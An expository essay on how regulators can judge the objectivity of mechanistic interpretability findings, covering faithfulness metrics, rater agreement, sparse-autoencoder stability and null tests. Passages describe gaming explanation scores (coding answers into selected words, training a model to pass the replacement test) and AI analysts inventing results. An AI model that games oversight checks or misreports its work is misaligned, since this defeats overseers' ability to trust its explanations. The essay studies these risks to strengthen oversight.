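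Certification made circuits smaller. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the indirect object task reached full accuracy with 58% fewer connections than ordinary circuits, but still kept 13% of the network's connections, about 4,200. For images of digital watches, the method kept neurons that respond to dials and watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists.

The accuracy figures for image models are less impressive than they look. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own category, and a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails is also a questionable description of what the network does.

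Certification usefully protects against a lucky or careless selection of examples, but the guarantee holds only while the discovery software and its settings stay the same. This is the greater limitation for the two analysts, who could use different methods and each certify a circuit, one in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Anani and colleagues also tuned *p* and *τ* for each language task and reported the best combination.

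### When a language model writes the label

The components in a stable list still need labels, and language models now write many of these from example passages, as in the procedure of Paulo and colleagues. The process looks mechanical because no person writes the labels.

Labelling with a model can be objective in the procedural sense. If everyone uses the same model, instructions, passages and random seed, they should get the same label. But a company may change or withdraw a model that it offers only online, and then nobody can repeat the work.

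But the process is not mechanical in the sense that atlas makers admired. A camera records a tissue section without interpreting it, while the labelling model has to select which common property of 40 passages matters, how broadly to describe it and which exceptions to ignore. A trained reader of X-rays makes the same kinds of choices. The model learned to make them from human writing, so it probably shares many human habits of classification. Running the model a million times is inexpensive and gives consistent labels, but each label still depends on these judgments.

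Anyone can read the program that translated Mahale's circuits into claims, find the line that separates "early" from "late" and object to it, even if that program, like every other, contains its author's judgment. Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way, and if people could, much of interpretability research would be unnecessary. Mahale's filing test therefore requires published code for the translation and rules out a language model.

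A better defence of automated labels is that people can test them, as Paulo and colleagues do with their scoring model. A label that predicts well deserves some trust because of its test results, whether or not a human wrote it. This evidence is weaker if the models that write and score the label are similar, because both may misinterpret a vague label in the same way. The regulator should treat an automated label as one model's interpretation, however consistent, and ask how well that model's labels performed on passages chosen by someone else.

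### Scores that depend on the scorer

If rules for finding circuits differ, a regulator might still hope to rank the results by a fixed score, such as faithfulness. But the score involves choices of its own. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six that anyone must make when removing the rest of the network to test a circuit:

- the size of the units, from whole attention heads to sparse features
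- whether to remove units, connections or longer routes
- what to put in their place
- whether to do this at every word or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Its example options allow 384 combinations, though some may make little sense. The published studies it compares all differ from one another in at least one choice, so their faithfulness scores measure slightly different things.

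One such choice is which connections to keep during testing, and it can make a circuit look nearly perfect or nearly useless. Makou and colleagues tested the connections their circuits shared in two ways. In the strict test, they kept only those connections. In the lenient test, which they say most studies use, they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the lenient test, depending on the model.

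The formula can mislead as well. Faithfulness is often calculated as the change that the circuit produces in the output divided by the change that the full model produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's output changes by 0.80 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.72. Faithfulness is 0.9, close to the ideal value of 1. On another prompt the model's output changes by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.10. The difference is again 0.08, but faithfulness is now 5. Wu and colleagues found that very poor scores on individual prompts mostly arise when the full model's output barely changes, and do not mean that the circuit has failed.

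According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests of such properties to six known circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. This suggests that the tests can identify a good circuit, at least an artificial one.

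Companies can also raise a known score without improving their explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi, Singh and Lipton, 2023) shows that this is possible for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Two common scores test such explanations by deleting words. An explanation does well if the model's prediction stays about the same with only the chosen words and changes greatly without them. But texts with missing words look unlike ordinary texts, so a model can treat them differently. The researchers used this to raise both scores dramatically while leaving the model's predictions and explanations on ordinary texts unchanged.

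A third kind of score uses a separate model to check whether the chosen words support the prediction. The researchers used a different trick to raise it. They made the choice of words a code for the answer, for example by always selecting one word for one answer and a different word for the other. The score rose although the selection explained nothing.

Circuit scores also depend on unusual internal states, because researchers test a circuit by replacing activity in the rest of the network. A developer who knew the replacement method could in principle train a model to behave well under it. More ordinarily, a company can game the scores without special training by submitting the most flattering of several metrics, or by using the lenient test without mentioning the strict one.

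Preregistration makes this harder, since the company must name its metric before seeing the results. But Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, points out that it only partly restricts researchers and doesn't change their incentives. A company could run the analysis privately and then register the version that worked. The regulator would do better to have someone else choose the test prompts and the replacement method after the company has submitted its model and explanation.

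## Objectivity as agreement between observers

A regulator who lets an outsider test a company's explanation can check whether the two observers agree. Douglas would call their agreement concordant if they worked separately, and interactive if they reached it by criticizing each other's work.

Working separately stops observers from copying each other or deferring to the most senior person, but nobody points out what the others have overlooked. Discussion can reveal such mistakes, but it can also lead everyone to adopt the view of whoever argues best. A regulator can get some of the benefits of both by collecting each observer's verdict before they talk and keeping those verdicts on file.

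### Criticism that deserves the name

Longino does not count every discussion as a safeguard. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she sets four conditions for a community whose criticism can make its results more objective:

1. It has public places for criticism, and values criticism about as highly as original research.
2. Its members respond to criticism, and their views change over time because of it.
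3. Critics and the people they criticise share some public standards, so that both sides can see why an objection matters.
4. Nobody wins an argument through power or status alone, although differences in expertise may count.

An AI company's internal review would usually fall short of this standard, because the public cannot see it and the reviewers may report to the people whose work they review. Published research should do better, and one dispute shows how much.

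### Two accounts of one small network

The networks in this dispute learn to combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a row of items, and carrying out two in succession has the same effect as a single permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, which form a mathematical group. Each network takes two permutations as input and outputs their combination. It has only one hidden layer, and researchers can test it on all 14,400 possible pairs.

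Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to every permutation *a* so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations, an assignment called a representation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

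$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where *c*<sup>−1</sup> is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer, because *c*<sup>−1</sup> then undoes exactly what *a* and *b* did. The evidence looked strong. Scores calculated from just two representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the network's outputs, and deleting everything else from the outputs made the network's predictions better.

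Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that send item 1 to position 5". Each neuron adds a number for the left input to a number for the right input, and the two cancel when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of item and position, the network can identify any permutation of five items.

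Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, because a network that counts shared cosets would also produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the simplest representation, whose "matrices" are the numbers 1 and −1. If neurons signal membership by cancelling to zero, an activation function that also turns negative sums into zeros should lose information. When the researchers substituted a function that makes negative sums positive, the network's already tiny error shrank further, which they said the matrix account did not predict.

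Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Both papers appeared at the same leading conference. The exchange therefore met several of Longino's conditions fairly well, but it left two incompatible accounts in print. The two groups shared no standard for deciding when an explanation of a network is complete.

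### What resolved the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. Each neuron's weights came from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. Any neuron built this way shows both the link to a single representation that Chughtai and colleagues had found and the sorting into cosets that Stander and colleagues had found. Conversely, a neuron's response to one input can have both properties only if it has this structure. Each group had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons together produce the answer.

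The new account also explained why networks learned one representation far more often than another whose matrices were the same size, which the first paper had left unexplained. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation requires at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

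Wu and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which requires an explanation to yield a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to the next best.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the preference is larger than the possible difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

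Anyone can measure a network's accuracy by trying every input, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the calculation faster. Using the new explanation took about a third as long as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for all 100. The matrix explanation also gave no useful guarantee, because it did not specify how the hidden layer carries out the multiplication.

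The new explanation gave no guarantee for about half of the networks in this test, and many of these turned out to deviate from it. A guarantee of 0% also does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a calculation requires choices that may have been too pessimistic.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still favored that account. If both groups had agreed in advance to rely on those experiments, they could have agreed on an account that was at best incomplete. Criticism kept the question open and showed where the matrix account was weak. A new observation, together with a test that an incomplete explanation was likely to fail, settled most of the question.

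### Keeping criticism in public

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for continuous review, which goes on after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, objections and partial results at any time. Such material is now scattered across chat servers, social media and private messages, where outsiders rarely find it. Readers know only from a line in the acknowledgements that Stander and Chughtai discussed their disagreement.

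Advice that proved useful on the platform would become guidelines, which users could revise like a Wikipedia article. The platform would also record which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. When Wu and colleagues showed that certain experiments could not rule out a false account, readers could have used such a record to find every claim that relied on similar experiments.

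This would provide Longino's public places for criticism and, over time, her shared standards. It could not make anyone respond to criticism, and Lan and colleagues concede that the platform would be of little use without active participants. Most participants would probably be interpretability researchers, who may share blind spots. A regulator could reduce this risk by paying people from other fields, such as statisticians, to take part.

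### Agreement beyond chance

When observers work separately, the regulator needs a measure of how well they agree. The percentage of cases on which they agree can mislead, because two people who say yes to almost everything will agree on almost everything. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate that chance alone would produce, then

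$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is negative if observers agree less often than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators check whether the labels of 200 features fit, with these invented results:

| | Second annotator: fits | Second annotator: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: fits | 181 | 9 | 190 |
| First annotator: does not fit | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

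The annotators agree on 182 labels, or 91%. But each accepts 95% of the labels, so they would agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²) by chance alone. Kappa is therefore 0.005 divided by 0.095, or about 0.05. It is this low because the annotators rarely reject the same label. Of the 19 labels in the table that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only one.

Suppose instead that the sample had contained many more bad labels, and that both annotators accepted 91, both rejected 91, and they disagreed about 18, as before. Raw agreement would still be 91%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.82. When most labels in a sample are good, a low kappa may only mean that there were too few bad labels to show whether the annotators can recognise one, so it does not prove that they were guessing.

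Kappa and similar measures can be low or undefined even when raters almost always agree. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters looking for explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI agreed 96% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.10. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two raters gave all 11 items the same score on one question, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. A regulator should therefore ask for the full table of ratings as well as kappa.

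### How far raters agree about explanations

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about whether observers agree. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about parts of a network, such as which filters in an image classifier respond to dogs. For each of two networks, nine people scored the system's answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including usefulness and trustworthiness. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance, was almost exactly zero for both networks. The raters gave identical scores 32% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons for one network and 76% for the other.

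Chouman and colleagues regard this as strong practical agreement, and say kappa was low because experts were stricter than beginners. The experts' average scores were indeed 0.4 to 0.65 points lower. But scores that average about 4 on a five-point scale are bound to be close together. Two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would give identical scores 33% of the time and be at most one point apart 78% of the time, almost exactly the rates the study found.

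Differences in strictness also don't explain why the raters hardly agreed on which qualities were best. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similarly people rank things, so it does not change if someone scores everything a point lower. For the raters' rankings of the seven qualities, it was 0.26 for one network and 0.08 for the other.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found much better agreement. They built an AI agent that explains the link between the inputs that activate a sparse autoencoder feature and the outputs the feature promotes. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute". Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders separately judged 40 of these explanations without seeing the system's own scores. Their verdicts on whether an explanation was plausible enough to pass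 matched in 92.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.826.

The two studies differed in almost every respect. Liu and colleagues used two specialists instead of a mixture of beginners and experts, and reduced their ratings to pass or fail. They asked whether the evidence supported a specific connection. The answer to the other study's question, "can the user trust this explanation?", also depends on how much each rater requires before trusting an explanation. Liu and colleagues also chose features with low, middling and high scores, so the raters saw both good and bad explanations. If each rater had passed 95% of the explanations, the same 92.5% agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.2.

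Comparing the two studies cannot show which of these differences mattered most. It is more informative to compare how well the same people agree on different questions. Liu and colleagues' specialists also classified each connection as one of three types, and on this question their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.576.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. AI agents explained 84 small circuits whose workings the researchers already knew, and two computer science graduate students rated a sample of the results.

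| Raters | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nine per network, from beginners to experts (Chouman and colleagues) | Seven qualities of an answer | −0.02 and −0.01 |
| Two specialists (Liu and colleagues) | Whether an explanation is plausible enough to pass | 0.83 |
| The same two specialists | Which of three types of connection it describes | 0.58 |
| Two graduate students (Khan and colleagues) | Whether the description of the whole task matches the known answer | 0.96 |
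| The same two students | How well the description of a component matches the known answer | 0.80 |
| The same two students | How well a planned experiment tests the agent's hypothesis | 0.46 |

The students agreed almost perfectly when they could compare a description with the right answer. They agreed much less on whether an experiment would test a hypothesis, and in a second round with more AI models, kappa for this question was only 0.37. An outside expert who reviews an explanation of a new model has no right answer to compare it with and must instead judge whether the company's experiments test its claims. The high figures in the table are therefore weak evidence of how far two such experts would agree.

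### Seventy teams and one dataset

All these raters judged explanations that someone else had produced. Observers have more opportunity to disagree when each carries out a whole analysis. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams brain scans of 108 people, taken while they decided whether to accept gambles. The teams had to say whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses linking possible gains or losses to activity in a particular part of the brain.

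No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. Of the teams, 84% reported support for one hypothesis, about 6% for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% for each of the remaining five. On average, one team in five disagreed with the majority. Yet the teams' maps of brain activity were often very similar before they applied a threshold, even when their conclusions differed, so some of the disagreement arose only when teams used the maps to decide whether a hypothesis was supported.

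An equivalent for interpretability could give dozens of teams the same language model and a list of claims, such as "the heads that copy the name are in the last three layers". The teams would choose their own prompts, metrics and thresholds. This would show how often real analysts make each choice, which Mahale's grid of settings cannot. Three additions would make the results more useful:

- The teams should submit a score for every component as well as their verdicts, so that the organisers can see whether disagreement arises before or after the threshold.
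- At least one network should contain a planted mechanism. The imaging study could measure agreement but not correctness, because nobody knew the true answers.
- After submitting their verdicts, the teams should read each other's work and answer again. The organisers could then see whether criticism moves teams towards the planted mechanism or only towards each other.

The organisers would also have to record what each team did, and a list of choices drawn up in advance would probably be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration. The choices its organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Balaji and colleagues therefore use language models to extract the choices from each team's code and written report, and have a person check the resulting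 list.

### When observers share their errors

Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that observers would not all make the same mistake. Suppose two observers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. With equal numbers of yes and no answers, kappa would be 0.36 for the observers with unrelated errors and 1 for those with identical errors, even though the second pair's agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

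In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, neither of the two annotators copied the other, but the way the sentences were selected led both to find patterns even for randomly chosen directions. Interpretability researchers may also use the same software, have learned from the same tutorials and expect to find the same kinds of circuit.

AI systems can have even more in common. Ten copies of one language model don't count as ten independent observers, because they all share the same training. Models from different developers are less alike, but their training texts still overlap.

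But AI analysts do not always agree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate, and let them choose how to do the rest of the analysis. Four language models, each with five different sets of instructions, carried out 4,946 analyses of three datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of these for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still reached different conclusions, and on one dataset they differed even on the direction of the effect.

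The instructions strongly encouraged some analysts to search for supporting results and told others that the hypothesis was implausible. The encouraged analysts reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. A company could therefore manufacture agreement by choosing suitable instructions, or by running hundreds of analyses and submitting only those that match. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis disclose the prompts as well as the code, and report the whole range of results.

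AI analysts can also agree because they remember the same publication. Khan and colleagues left the indirect object task out of their benchmark because, in pilot runs, some of the analysts repeated published findings instead of analysing the data. A regulator who asked three AI systems how GPT-2 small completes that task's sentence about Mary and John might receive three summaries of Wang and colleagues' paper rather than three independent analyses.

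The same problem affects AI systems that check other systems' work. The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own analyses, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, or it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The rejection rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

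Using a judge from another developer is a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write and score their explanations, then had GPT-5.6-Sol score them again without seeing the original scores. The two models agreed on 80% of the decisions about whether a connection between inputs and outputs should pass. But models from different developers can agree with each other and still differ from people. When Chouman and colleagues had two AI judges score the coherence of answers about one network, the averages were 4.91 and 4.94, while the human average was 4.16. The two AI judges were further apart on most other qualities. It is also possible that the human raters were wrong, rather than the AI judges.

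A regulator can measure how many errors two observers share by giving both the same networks with planted mechanisms and comparing their wrong answers. Their agreement about a new model is substantial evidence if they usually fail on different networks, but the second observer, whether a person or an AI system, adds little if they fail on the same ones.

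## Objectivity as a result that survives a change of instrument

Observers who use the same instrument can all be misled by its faults, even if they work independently. A regulator can guard against this by checking whether a finding survives a change of instrument, which is the idea behind convergent objectivity. The test for manipulable objectivity is whether people can use the finding as a tool. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave influential arguments for both in the early 1980s.

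### Microscopes, grids and electrons

Hacking asked why biologists are entitled to believe what they see through a microscope. One of his examples was a pattern of small dark spots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The microscope might have produced the spots, but biologists found spots in the same places when they looked at the same cells with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image with light instead of electrons. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern.

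Biologists placed their specimens on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square so that they could find the same cell again. Technicians made these grids by drawing a large one and shrinking it photographically. Hacking argued that nobody can seriously doubt the microscope's picture of the grid, because people made the grid to look that way. The grid serves the same purpose as a mechanism that researchers plant in a neural network.

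His other argument, which Douglas took as her model for manipulable objectivity, was that scientists need not doubt that electrons exist once they can use them as tools. For example, physicists looking for quarks changed the electric charge of a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons.

### The organelle that came from the fixative

The mesosome is a hard case for both arguments. From the 1950s, electron micrographs of bacteria showed pouches of folded membrane attached to the inside of the cell membrane. Biologists named them mesosomes and suggested that they helped cells divide, build walls or produce energy. Researchers in many laboratories saw them, and biochemists isolated and analysed what they took to be mesosomes. By the early 1980s, most biologists had concluded that the pouches were artefacts of preparing the cells for microscopy.

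Biologists usually prepared bacteria for the electron microscope by soaking them in a chemical fixative such as osmium tetroxide, removing the water, embedding the cells in plastic and cutting thin slices. When they froze the cells quickly without fixing them first, mesosomes were small and rare, or absent. The evidence was confusing for years because some frozen cells still showed mesosomes.

Philosophers still disagree about how biologists reached their verdict on mesosomes. Nicolas Rasmussen (1993), in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes*, argued that "trust what independent methods agree on" is too vague to explain it, because biologists had several methods and the rule gave them no way to decide which ones to count. Sylvia Culp (1994) replied in *Defending Robustness* that the rule did work. She considered two methods independent if researchers rely on different theoretical assumptions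 to interpret their data, and by this measure the results without mesosomes had broader support. Robert Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, thought that biologists had reasoned more directly, by asking which preparations were reliable (for example, whether a fixative damages membranes) and believing the results from those they judged reliable.

Culp and Hudson seem to disagree less than they suggest. Using different microscopes does not provide independent evidence if the same fixative creates the pouches in both specimens, but preparing the specimens differently can, even with a single microscope. Whether two methods are independent therefore depends on the suspected error, and judging whether they share it requires the kind of knowledge about each method that Hudson describes.

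### The same autoencoder with another seed

A sparse autoencoder is also an instrument, since researchers use the features it learns to study a network's activity. One of the smallest changes to this instrument is to retrain it from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the network and training data the same.

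Features have no fixed order, so the researchers paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other in the way that made the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

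Separate training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Runs of a smaller autoencoder on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. In a comparison of nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the others.

Many features without a partner still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and in 86.5% of test passages its label correctly predicted whether it was active. The feature it was matched with in the other run responded to letters inside longer, often foreign words. An analyst with only the first run would have had no reason to suspect that the legal feature depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete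 list of what the network "truly" uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Just over half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and a tenth were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer). However, the autoencoders were smaller, and the criterion for reappearance was easier to meet because it ignored the encoder direction.

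Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. Both studies mainly used a type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each word. An older type, which instead penalises the total strength of the features, was much more stable. In the GPT-2 study, fewer than 1% of the older type's features were unstable, but it reproduced the network's activity less accurately.

Training with another seed keeps the same data, training objective and assumption that activity is a sum of directions, so any error they cause will recur. Mesosomes, which were artifacts of chemical fixation, kept appearing for the same reason as long as people fixed the cells in the usual way. Reappearing under a new seed is therefore an easy test. A feature that fails it is suspect, but even one that reappears in all 96 runs could be an artifact of the method.

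### A plane with no fixed axes

An unstable feature may still reflect something stable. Suppose that part of a network's activity always lies in a plane, and that two autoencoders each describe the plane with three features. In the first run the features point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and in the second at 60°, 180° and 300°. Feature strengths cannot be negative, but either set can reach every point in the plane by adding at most two features. For example, if **a** and **b** are directions of length one from the first and second run, the point (2, √3) is

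$$3\,\mathbf{a}_{0^\circ} + 2\,\mathbf{a}_{120^\circ} \;=\; 3\,\mathbf{b}_{60^\circ} + 1\,\mathbf{b}_{300^\circ}$$

The closest features from the two runs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both runs find the same plane and rebuild the activity perfectly. The next run will contradict an analyst who reports a feature at 0°, but not one who reports the plane.

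The preference for few active features can fix the axes if activity is concentrated in particular directions. If many inputs produced activity exactly at 0°, a run with a feature at 0° could represent them with that feature alone, and training would favour this solution. If activity is spread evenly around the plane, no direction has this advantage. Other methods fix the axes with different assumptions. Barez and colleagues mention one that provably recovers the original features if they are statistically independent and there are no more of them than the activity has dimensions, but language models probably do not meet these conditions.

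Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and twenty lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. The twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the plane itself.

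In GPT-2, too, the directions that summarised one run's unstable features accounted for another run's almost as well. But the shared region was much larger than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two runs can more easily agree on such a large region, and an analyst learns less from it about what the network represents. The paper also cautions that not all unstable features may arise in this way.

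The unstable features contributed less to the network's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Their labels also tended to describe spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. A safety case that relies on a stable feature therefore depends less on the choice of seed, provided someone has trained enough autoencoders to know which features are stable.

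### A dead salmon and other null tests

Researchers can expose an artefact by changing the instrument, or by pointing the same instrument at something that cannot contain what they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a test of the second kind. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to follow the task.

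The error was statistical. The analysis separately tested each of the thousands of small volumes that make up a brain scan. If chance produces a positive result in one test out of 1,000, 10,000 tests will produce about ten. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's response.

Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights as a control. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and recalculated their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. Some popular kinds of map barely changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

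In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes with randomised weights. In many settings, the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. The features of a random network can still be meaningful, because the input text has structure, some of which survives random calculations. A feature of such a network may respond to Arabic script, but this is no evidence that the network has learned anything about Arabic.

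A null test can also provide a number. Suppose a method gives the trained network a score of *s*, and somebody applies the same method to *R* copies with random weights. The usual estimate of how often a random network would do as well is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least } s}{R + 1}$$

If none of 99 random copies reaches *s*, then *p* is 0.01. This would rule out the explanation that the method, the architecture and the data were enough to produce the score without training. Beating pure guessing would not be enough to rule it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple classifier that could use the activity of an untrained BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance.

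Random weights are only one possible null. Researchers can also randomise a single block to test whether the finding depends on it, or use a partly trained copy of the network to see when the finding appears during training. Each null rules out only the alternative it represents.

Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one more reliably than automated label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, although their automated labels could still score well. The trained GPT-2 had a large set of stable features, which therefore depends on something the network learned.

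Passing a null test shows that a finding depends on training, but not that the features have the right labels or that the network uses them. Many incompatible explanations of a trained network could pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the field's deeper problem, and recommends more targeted interventions when a network has several routes to the same answer.

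### Steering through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing one direction in a network's activity can change the output as predicted even when that direction is not part of the mechanism. They illustrated this with a network that only copies its input. Hacking's argument about electrons suggests, by contrast, that a successful intervention should be enough to show that the direction is part of the mechanism.

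The network has three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 is disconnected and unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but normally does not. An analyst wants to make the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
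| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum of units 1 and 2 from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1. This gives unit 2 a value of 2, which no input produces, and the output changes exactly as the analyst wanted. An analyst who looked only at the output could report that the network stores its input in the sum of units 1 and 2, but in normal operation the signal passes only through unit 3.

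Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended, to find a direction that was supposed to carry the information about which name comes first. They searched both the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components cannot read, and patched again.

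| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 128% | 63% |

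The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect in this test, while the one in the residual stream kept most of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore called the first an illusion and considered the second faithful. As a null test, they also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and argued that the test also rules out good explanations. When the test is applied to unit 3 of the copying network, the output makes only 20% of the intended change, reaching 1.8 instead of 5, although everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the signal.

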